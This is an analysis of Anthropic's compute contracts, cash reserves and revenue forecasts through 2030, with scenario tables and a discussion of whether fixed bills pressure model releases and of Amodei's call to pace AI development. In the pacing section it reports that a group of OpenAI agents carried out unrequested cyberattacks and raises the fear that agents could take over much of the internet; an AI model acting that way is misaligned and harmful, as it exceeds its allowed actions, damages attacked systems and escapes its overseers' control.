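On September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in all. Nolan reports total liquidity of $146.6 billion, including a credit line that Anthropic could still draw on, so the credit line must be worth about $14.7 billion.

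Tully reports that the October 26 filing shows $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, presumably as of June 30. If so, the total rose by about $10 billion during the quarter in which Anthropic reported its operating loss. Some of the increase may have come from investors or lenders.

Most of the reserve came from investors, including $65 billion from a single funding round in late May. With no revenue, the reserve would cover more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate. It would last less than two years at the rate of the payments due in the 12 months after September 30, which totaled $69.8 billion in the November 2 amendment.

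## How much revenue would the commitments require, and what could prevent it?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Its signed contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than a full year's revenue at that rate. The payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year. Anthropic has to keep growing to make them, and most of its customers haven't committed to keep buying.

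### Revenue needed for the signed contracts

Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall before the end of 2030. If that amount counts from September 30, 2026, it covers four and a quarter years:

$451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 = about $106 billion a year

The revenue Anthropic would need to pay such a bill depends on what other costs that revenue must cover. The illustrative amounts below assume that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already ordered.

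| Revenue per compute dollar | What the ratio represents | Revenue needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | Pays for compute and nothing else | about $106 billion |
| $1.57 | Third-quarter break-even, without the donation charge | about $166 billion |
| $1.72 | Actual ratio in the third quarter of 2026 | about $183 billion |
| $2.08 | Actual ratio in the second quarter of 2026 | about $221 billion |
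| $3.33 | A 70% margin after all compute | about $354 billion |

The break-even ratio was about $1.90 in the first half of the year. It fell because compute grew faster than staff, marketing and other costs, so those costs now add less to each dollar of compute. If that continues, Anthropic could break even on somewhat less than $166 billion in revenue.

The last row comes from Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the public filing, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44% and said it would have to reach about 70% for the company to survive its commitments. The gross margin turned out to be 85%, but that excludes the cost of training models. Rolfes was probably including research, since his 44% is close to the 45% of revenue that remained after all compute costs. By that measure, a 70% margin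 is more than survival requires, because it would give Anthropic an operating margin of around 40% if other costs stayed at their third-quarter share of revenue.

The table also mixes payments with expenses, which can fall in different periods. For example, if the rent on a long operating lease rises every year, the expense exceeds the cash paid in the early years, because accountants spread the total cost evenly over the lease. Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense was about $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $70.7 billion due over the following year. Most of the difference is probably new capacity, but some could be payment in advance.

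These sums leave out some likely spending. EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total in the November 2 amendment. This is probably the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic had estimated a week earlier at $125 billion to $150 billion. If a third of these payments came due by the end of 2030, the average bill would be about $119 billion a year, and Anthropic would need about $205 billion of revenue to keep its third-quarter ratio.

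### How that compares with the forecasts

Anthropic's own revenue projection is close to the required amount. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, cites two people familiar with the company's finances for a 2028 forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion. That year is a fair comparison with the average annual compute bill because the midpoint of the period from October 2026 to December 2030 is November 2028. The forecast would give Anthropic between $1.79 and $1.88 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, enough for only a modest profit.

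Anthropic would have to grow by about 75% a year, or 15% a quarter, from its third-quarter revenue pace to reach the required revenue. It grew 47% in the third quarter, which makes the target look easy.

However, that 47% compares averages for two whole quarters, and much of the growth may have come before July. Anthropic reported a run rate of more than $65 billion in July, which Rolfes converts to about $5.4 billion a month. If July's revenue was $5.4 billion, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion, only 7% more. That implies growth of roughly 13% a quarter, slightly below the rate the forecast needs. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may base its run rate on a different month or calculate it differently from its quarterly revenue. Fourth-quarter results will be a much better test.

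Anthropic beat its own recent forecast. According to Wang, it had projected second-quarter revenue of at least $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. It reported $11.6 billion and $974 million. But forecasting a quarter that is nearly over is much easier than forecasting 2028.

Goldman Sachs analysts forecast far more revenue, $685 billion in 2030, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). They expect $586 billion of that to come from businesses. Goldman helped lead the share sale, so it had an interest in a high forecast.

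Stanciuc describes Goldman's forecast as well ahead of Anthropic's, but the two are for different years. Anthropic's revenue could be $195 billion in 2028 and reach $685 billion in 2030 if it grew 87% a year. Goldman is therefore assuming that the growth Anthropic projects would continue, and even speed up a little, when the company was already very large.

Goldman's analysts expect Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on compute by 2030, which gives about $1.71 of revenue per dollar of compute, almost exactly the third-quarter ratio. Anthropic's free cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, but they don't expect it to be positive again until 2030. So even in a very optimistic forecast from one of its own banks, Anthropic spends more cash than it takes in for several years. The $400 billion is more than three times the average annual bill under Anthropic's signed contracts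 from late 2027 to 2030, so Goldman is assuming Anthropic will buy a great deal of compute it hasn't yet ordered.

### Long contracts with suppliers, short ones with customers

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts run for seven to ten years, but most of its customers have made no comparable commitment. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Businesses that pay by usage accounted for about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of the company's $16.3 billion in first-half revenue.

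Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

As of June 2026, Anthropic had about $587 billion of purchase commitments and leases that hadn't yet started, about 54 times the $10.8 billion or so of future revenue that its customers had contracted for. The contracted revenue, known as remaining performance obligations, includes what customers have paid for services they haven't yet received and what they still owe under non-cancelable contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). It equals less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

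Anthropic has to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion even if demand for Claude falls. Microsoft also buys Claude for its own staff, and it reportedly cut that budget by more than a third during 2026.

The ratio of 54 to 1 makes the danger look greater than it is. A supermarket chain signs 20-year leases even though its shoppers have no obligation to return. Its revenue is still fairly predictable, because people need food and the nearest alternative may be several miles away. Rolfes similarly describes Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. How predictable that revenue is depends on how easily customers can do without Claude or replace it. Many business programs reach a model through a standard software connection, so a customer can often try a competitor's model easily. Switching would be slower and riskier for a company that has built Claude into many of its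 daily processes.

#### Dependence on a few customers

Two unnamed customers provided 24% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue if one of them decided to spend less, and large buyers are also in the best position to demand discounts or develop a replacement.

Many investors guess that the two were Microsoft and Meta, according to 新智元's *Claude太贵了！微软砍掉超三成预算，Meta用户直接腰斩* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's customers. The sums are plausible for 2025, when 12% of revenue was about $550 million, but less so for 2026. Meta was spending $105 million in 28 days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is about $1.4 billion a year, or 2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Microsoft's original budget for internal use, a little over $1 billion for the year, was an even smaller share. Either company may spend more in other ways, such as by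 including Claude in products it sells. But unless that spending is very large, Anthropic now depends less on the two than the 2025 figure suggests.

### Customers that have cut back

The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to about 30,000, according to The Information's early October report, *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*. Layoffs explain some of the drop, but Meta has also built its own coding tools, and one of them already has more than 30,000 users.

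Microsoft gave Claude Code to thousands of engineers in December 2025. They liked it, and it cost Microsoft $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. By May 2026 Microsoft had canceled most of the licenses and was moving staff to its own GitHub Copilot.

The direct loss to Anthropic is small. A third of Microsoft's budget is roughly $350 million. If Meta's spending had halved along with its number of users, Anthropic would have lost another $1.4 billion a year. Together, these amounts are under 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, and it added about 12 times as much in the third quarter. Meta's spending may have fallen by less than half, because the remaining users cost about $3,500 each over four weeks and those who stopped may have been the ones who used it least.

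The two cases matter more as a warning that other large customers might also cut their use. Both companies cut back on a popular tool because its cost rose with its popularity. Most other customers can't train their own models, but they can buy cheaper ones.

Many companies were reconsidering their AI bills by the summer of 2026. Some employers had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, and Meta had held an internal competition (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). Vincent Gusdorf, who leads AI analysis at the credit rating agency Moody's, told O'Brien that the bills made people realize they needed to use the tools wisely.

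Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If that is true, some of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 came from use that customers didn't intend and wouldn't repeat.

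Axios published this in early June, soon after Anthropic filed its confidential draft. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter, so the complaints didn't stop total spending from growing, though they may have slowed it. Growth is estimated to have slowed within the third quarter, which may reflect the complaints, but could also reflect a shortage of computing power that kept Anthropic from selling more.

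### Falling prices and stronger competitors

Anthropic can lose revenue even if its customers do just as much work with AI. They can switch to a cheaper Claude model, pay less for the same model, or move to a competitor.

Many Anthropic customers had chosen a cheaper Claude model by August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a Financial Times analysis of 70,000 companies' payments, based on data from the payments firm Ramp. Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, accounted for only about 11% of their spending on Anthropic. Miles Clements of Accel, a large investor in Anthropic, said, "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier". Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 5.

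These customers were still paying Anthropic, and a smaller model usually needs less computing power per token, so Anthropic's profit on each dollar of sales may not fall much. The greater risk is that training expensive models stops being worthwhile. If most customers are content with last year's model, Anthropic can't easily charge a high price for the new one, and a competitor only has to match the old one to win them over.

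Lower prices reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or about 3.4%. If prices fell by the same percentage every quarter, they would be 13% lower after a year. A further price cut of about 8% in the third quarter would have eliminated Anthropic's operating profit before the donation charge, assuming no change in use or costs.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has also proved unstable. Axios reports that Ramp's data showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter against OpenAI partly to problems with how Fable retains data. Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", whereas Anthropic has signed contracts for twice as long.

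Open-weight models could push prices down further. Their developers publish the parameters, so any company can run the models on its own chips or buy access from the cheapest host. Matt Rogers, Mill's chief executive, told Axios that some of these models were as good as the expensive ones and called switching an "existential" risk. That is one executive's opinion, and Anthropic's sales so far show that many businesses disagree.

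Nvidia, a more unusual competitor, is reportedly developing open models. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes argues that Nvidia can offer them very cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips. Nvidia can recover the cost of a free model if it leads more companies to buy those chips, while Anthropic has to earn its money from the model itself. Claude also runs on Nvidia's chips, so one of Anthropic's suppliers could be helping to lower the price of Claude.

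### Why demand could hold

Anthropic's existing customers have greatly increased their spending. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% on September 30, 2026. This means that a group of customers who spent $1 million a year earlier would be spending about $9 million by that date, even after subtracting those who left.

Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same periods, roughly three quarters of third-quarter revenue came from customers it already had. That is good evidence that businesses find Claude useful enough to keep buying more. It also means Anthropic's growth depends mostly on existing customers spending more, and those customers are now examining their bills.

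Lower prices can increase total spending if customers respond by using much more. Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and gives them access to AI models, provides an example. In July its customers used 59% more tokens while the average price per token fell by 13.6%, Rolfes says. Their spending rose by 37%:

1.59 × 0.864 = 1.37

Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The data cover one platform in one month, and some of the growth would probably have happened without cheaper tokens.

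More revenue also doesn't necessarily mean more revenue per dollar of compute. In Vercel's case, the companies supplying the models had to produce 59% more tokens for 37% more money. If each token cost them as much as before, their revenue per dollar of serving costs fell by 13.6%. Anthropic gains from this kind of growth only if its cost per token falls about as quickly as the price.

Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell sharply as a share of revenue in the year to mid-2026, and cheaper long-term capacity should help lower it further. Research spending is harder to cut because Anthropic has to produce a competitive new model every few months.

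A shortage of capacity is another reason to expect growth. Customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had in 2026, so it can sell more as new data centers open. This is good evidence of growth in the near term but weak evidence of growth in 2029, when Anthropic will have several times as much capacity to sell.

New uses could fill some of it. An agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, may read files, write code, test it and try again for hours, using many more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. Rolfes expects agents to increase the number of tokens per task, and sees financial services and healthcare as the next test of whether Anthropic can win large, repeatable business. He also expects Anthropic to start charging for completed tasks instead of tokens. Customers could then predict their bills more easily, and Anthropic would keep the savings if it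 found a cheaper way to do the work.

Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more secure. Kahn reports that it offers large customers lower token prices if they sign non-cancelable, multiyear contracts with a minimum spend, much like the contracts it has signed with its own suppliers. The discount lowers revenue per dollar of compute, but it keeps customers from leaving on short notice. Even at ten times their June amount, these contracts would total $108 billion, about a quarter of the bills due by the end of 2030.

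### Three scenarios to the end of 2030

A simple model shows how much growth Anthropic needs to pay for the compute it has already ordered. It rests on these assumptions:

- Revenue starts from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year and grows steadily.
- Costs other than compute take 27 cents of each dollar of revenue, as they did in the third quarter, leaving out donations and share-based pay.
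- Anthropic pays $70.7 billion for compute in the first 12 months, then $117 billion a year, and orders nothing more.
- It starts with its September 30 reserve of $131.9 billion and receives no new money from investors or lenders.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Growth continues (75% a year) | Growth slows (25% a year) | Growth stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in the first 12 months | $96 billion | $78 billion | $68 billion |
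| Revenue in the 12 months to September 2030 | $516 billion | $152 billion | $68 billion |
| Total available for compute | $923 billion | $362 billion | $212 billion |
| Signed compute bills | $452 billion | $452 billion | $452 billion |
| Difference | $472 billion left over | $90 billion short | $240 billion short |

#### Growth continues

If revenue grew 75% a year, the rate Anthropic's 2028 projection requires, it would almost exactly cover all the company's costs in the first 12 months and slightly exceed them in the next 12. After that, it would far exceed the bills from contracts already signed.

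Anthropic wouldn't keep the $472 billion as profit. To serve so many customers, it would have to sign many more compute contracts, as Goldman expects. It would probably still need outside money at times, because it pays for training and new capacity before they bring in revenue.

The main danger in this case is late delivery, which would leave Anthropic short of computing power to sell, as it was in 2026.

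#### Growth slows

If its revenue grew 25% a year, Anthropic would spend more than it earned in each of the first four years, and its reserve would fall to about $40 billion in 2030. It could still meet all its signed commitments without new investors. The lowest steady growth rate that would allow this is about 19% a year, and at that rate the reserve would be empty at the end of 2030.

That 19% growth is a small fraction of Anthropic's growth so far and about a quarter of what its own projection requires, so the signed contracts are less dangerous than the headline totals suggest. But it would not be enough if Anthropic placed new orders or faced a price war, and about $449 billion of commitments would remain after 2030.

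Anthropic could reduce the bill by no longer signing contracts, leaving the SpaceX agreements early, and declining to go ahead with some deals whose conditions hadn't been met. The $213.8 billion of terminable or conditional commitments is nearly a quarter of the November 2 total. The SpaceX contract is the largest known commitment of this kind, so the total probably counts much of its full value.

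Cutting research would save less money than it seems, because many of the chips are on take-or-pay contracts, under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses them. Anthropic would save money only by using those chips to serve customers and canceling other capacity where it can.

Idle chips would also give Anthropic a reason to cut prices. It would have to pay for the chips whether or not it used them, so almost any sale would be better than none. Competitors with spare capacity would have the same incentive, so slower growth across the industry could start a price war that slows growth further.

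#### Growth stops

If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic would fall short by about $21 billion in the first 12 months and about $67 billion each year after that. Its reserve would run out around May 2029.

The November share sale postpones that date. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares, before fees, and Stanciuc reports a separate $26 billion placement with Google, Nvidia and others. If Anthropic received all of that money, its reserve would last until almost exactly the end of 2030. Ending the SpaceX contract early could also reduce the $240 billion shortfall by up to $90 billion, if the signed total includes the contract's full value.

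Anthropic could also draw on supplier financing, but some of it is tied to targets that the company might miss if its growth stalled. It could try to resell spare computing power where its contracts allow, but it would find few buyers if demand for AI had stopped growing everywhere.

Anthropic would probably have to renegotiate with its suppliers well before the reserve ran out. Google and Amazon, as shareholders, and Broadcom, as guarantor of the chip debt, would lose heavily if it failed, so they would have good reason to accept lower or later payments. Lenders to the smaller data center companies would have less to gain from waiting, especially if another tenant wanted the building.

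## Why did Anthropic commit so far ahead, and can it still slow down?

Eight months before the Journal's report, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why he wasn't ordering the largest data centers available if he expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei replied that a company has to order a data center a year or two before it opens, when nobody knows how much revenue it will bring in.

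Amodei was more confident about the technology than about how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive within one to three years, and that the revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at the slowest. Even if AI could design a cure for every disease, the cures would still need clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing. He said the result "can be ruinous" if the forecast is off by a couple of years.

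### Amodei's argument in numbers

Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare for that, Anthropic would have to commit in advance to $1 trillion of compute per year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

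The table compares that order with one for $300 billion a year, a smaller amount that Amodei also mentioned. Its figures leave out staff and other costs, and are based on another of Amodei's examples, in which each dollar of compute can support at most $1.50 of revenue.

| Demand at the end of 2027, per year | With $1 trillion of compute | With $300 billion of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth continues) | breaks even | $150 billion left, $550 billion of demand unmet |
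| $800 billion (slightly slower growth) | $200 billion short | $150 billion left, $350 billion of demand unmet |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | $750 billion short | $50 billion short |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth, a year late) | $900 billion short | $200 billion short |

The larger order works only if the forecast is almost exactly right. Amodei said that even with $800 billion of revenue, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". With the smaller order, the company turns away more than half its potential sales in the best case, but its worst loss is much smaller.

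Patel objected that a company could use spare chips for AI research. Amodei agreed that this would help somewhat, but said each extra dollar of research compute achieves less than the one before, and the company might go bankrupt before it benefited from the research. He said Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth, but not for a tenfold increase every year. He had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet".

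He had raised the same worry before in an interview with Fortune, where he asked, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" TechDefused reports that he also doubted an unnamed competitor's plan to go from a $74 billion loss to a profit within two years.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's customers wanted more computing power than it had bought. On the tenfold path, revenue would have been running at about $42 billion a year by mid-August, but third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, about 60% more. Anthropic hadn't bought enough computing power even for the tenfold path, so a shortage was likely. Amodei said the company hadn't planned for how fast it grew early in the year.

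Other AI companies were short of compute too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "hard decisions on what models we actually train" and doubted that the shortage would ease soon, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that it was competing with some of the world's largest technology companies, Forlini reports. If Anthropic waits until demand is clearer, a competitor may take the capacity first.

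Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months before delivery, and demand is very hard to forecast over that period. Starting from $68 billion a year, revenue after 18 months would be about:

- $91 billion a year if it grew 5% a quarter.
- $142 billion if it grew 13% a quarter, the estimated pace within the third quarter.
- $686 billion if it grew 47% a quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters.

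Anthropic orders early because of this lead time. It probably signs contracts for 10 or 20 years because developers need long contracts to borrow money, and because short-term capacity costs significantly more.

Anthropic also wants compute for more than current sales. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Chips would then do work that human researchers do now, so the company could need more chips even if sales were flat.

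Anthropic also has a safety argument for growth. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* (2026), the company argues in its draft prospectus that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can better draw competitors toward safer practices if it leads the field, though he acknowledges that leading also speeds up AI development.

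#### Did Amodei abandon his own rule?

Anthropic's signed commitments rose from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $895.4 billion on November 2, 2026. The annual bills are still far smaller relative to revenue than the order Amodei called ruinous, although the increase looks like a reversal. In his example, the compute would have cost 100 times Anthropic's revenue at the time of the order. The company's signed bills average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, or 1.7 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

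The length of the contracts is a bigger departure from Amodei's example, which covered five years. Some of Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. He worried about being wrong by a year or two, and nobody can forecast demand for AI computing in the 2040s that closely.

### Buying too little and buying too much

Amodei gave Patel a simple model of what happens when a company misjudges demand. In it, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, and every $50 billion of that compute used to serve customers supports $150 billion of revenue. The company has already paid for the compute, so demand determines how much is left for research. The table applies the model to different levels of demand.

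| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | $10 billion loss |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion profit |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion profit |

In the bottom row, the company bought too little compute. It makes an excellent profit but has little compute left to develop the next model, and customers may leave when a competitor releases a better one. In the top row, it bought too much and loses money but has plenty of compute for research. A high profit can therefore be a sign that an AI company has ordered too little compute. Anthropic may have been an example in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit but then had to buy expensive short-term capacity in the third.

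If Anthropic buys too little compute, it pays extra for short-term capacity and loses an unknown amount of sales. It can fix a mild shortage within months by paying more, but if the shortage lasts, some customers may move to competitors and stay there.

Buying too much compute would be harder to fix than buying too little, because Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips. In the earlier scenario where revenue stops growing, it would fall short by about $67 billion a year from late 2027. Anthropic has already suffered from buying too little, but it won't know whether it has now bought too much until much more of its new capacity arrives.

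### OpenAI's $750 billion is a different number

In July 2026, OpenAI raised its planned compute spending to $750 billion by 2030. The Journal reported the same figure for Anthropic three months later, so the two companies' figures are easy to confuse.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the $750 billion counts | Signed contracts, plus up to $150 billion under negotiation | Planned spending |
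| Period | Mostly five to ten years, with Amazon's contract ending in 2036 | Until 2030 |
| Average per year through 2030 | about $106 billion, from contracts signed by November | about $167 billion, if the total covers July 2026 to December 2030 |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $13 billion |

OpenAI plans to spend its $750 billion sooner than Anthropic. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute spending, OpenAI would need about $287 billion of revenue a year, while Anthropic would need about $183 billion for its signed contracts.

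OpenAI won't necessarily spend more. A plan can include compute that a company hasn't yet ordered, while the $106 billion for Anthropic covers only signed contracts. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion in 2030 alone. If that is right, Anthropic's total through 2030 could come close to OpenAI's or exceed it.

OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was larger than OpenAI's for all of 2025.

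OpenAI is taking a more direct part in building data centers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that OpenAI will lead the design and financing of a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia, due to open in 2028. It also hopes to build a ten-gigawatt site in Ohio, which could involve up to $500 billion of debt. Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion of that. OpenAI could therefore end up with more capital expenditure of its own than Anthropic, which mostly rents its compute.

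### How fixed bills could discourage a delay

Anthropic sometimes has to decide whether to release a model now or spend longer testing it. There is no public evidence that a compute bill has ever decided the matter. The argument that its contracts make delay harder combines documented facts with inference:

1. Documented: Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 30, 2026, or roughly $18 billion a quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion.
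2. Documented: It must pay much of that even if it doesn't use the compute, while most of its customers can leave at short notice.
3. Plausible, but without published figures for Anthropic: A new model earns much of its money soon after release. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, writes that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up.
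4. Inference: Executives who are considering a delay see revenue that would fall and bills that would not, which gives them a reason to release sooner.

#### What the fixed bill adds

Another of Amodei's simplified examples can show how much of this pressure comes from the contracts. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run over the next year, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If a competitor will overtake the model on a fixed date, a three-month delay cuts its sales from 12 months to nine.

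| | No delay | Delay, paying only for compute used | Delay, with a fixed compute bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of running the model | $1.0 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cost of training it | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Profit | $2.0 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.0 billion |

In this example, the delay costs $0.75 billion without a fixed bill and $1 billion with one. Three quarters of the pressure to release would therefore exist even if the company could return its chips at any time. The fixed bill adds the other quarter, but only if the chips sit idle during the delay.

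#### A 90-day test

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Boards should find out which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and how the delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay. The aim is to learn in advance whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis.

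Anthropic would still owe nearly all its compute bills during the delay. Even the SpaceX agreements require 90 days' notice to cancel, so ending them would save nothing in that time.

Anthropic can afford one delay that keeps revenue flat for a quarter, because its existing models would still bring in money. If quarterly revenue stayed at $17.0 billion instead of growing 13%, the company would give up about $2.2 billion in sales, less than 2% of the $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments on September 30.

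A longer slowdown would cost more. A full year without growth would leave Anthropic about $21 billion short, as in the earlier scenario. Anthropic could also come under pressure long before it ran out of money, because a missed forecast might lower its share price and the value of its employees' stock.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

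His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

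Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on competitors and governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so Anthropic could follow the whole plan and still use the compute it has ordered.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

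Anthropic kept ordering compute after the essay. It expanded its SpaceX agreements in October, and on October 26 its partners announced another $63 billion of chip financing. These deals are compatible with Amodei's proposal, but they will give Anthropic much more capacity to develop models quickly if nobody agrees to limits.

#### What Anthropic tells investors

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It will let the evaluators in, but considers the rest of the plan useful only if the whole industry takes part. According to a report summarized by Fudan University, the usual reasoning is that if one laboratory stops while others continue, it falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

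Anthropic tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

This allows Anthropic to give up profit for safety, but the duty to balance doesn't determine how much. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business to investors.

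In his November follow-up, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He said the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term.

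#### How critics read it

Some critics think the call for a slowdown serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Others object that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed an earlier statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

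Berkowitz doubts that companies will restrain themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they can't be sure their competitors will do the same. But he also notes that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

A change in Anthropic's safety policy gives critics better evidence. In 2023, the company pledged not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would consider a pause only if it was a leader in AI and the risk of catastrophe was material.

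The compute contracts are unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic loosened the pledge, because it signed its large Google, Amazon and SpaceX deals after February. Competition alone could explain the change. But the contracts may make the pledge harder to restore.

### What would help Anthropic slow down

Anthropic could afford a delay, because its reserve would cover nearly two years of signed compute bills even with no revenue. But someone would also need the authority to order one.

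Outside shareholders who want faster sales can't easily take control of Anthropic and force a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

Outside investors can't easily force a delay either. Sharma notes that they can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

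Under Anthropic's risk policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The board and the trust must approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the risk unavoidable. Sharma calls these substantive safeguards but asks whether they would survive the financial pressure of a delay.

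#### Using the chips for something else

During a delay, Anthropic could use its chips to run existing models instead of leaving them idle. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If customers are waiting for capacity, moving chips from training to serving them could increase revenue, although each extra dollar spent this way would probably bring in less than the average. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips, which should make such a change easier.

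This works only while customers still want the existing models. Patel suggested that if a company stopped training, it would keep its profits for about two months before losing its margins to competitors. This would be much less of a problem if those competitors slowed down too. Amodei himself writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

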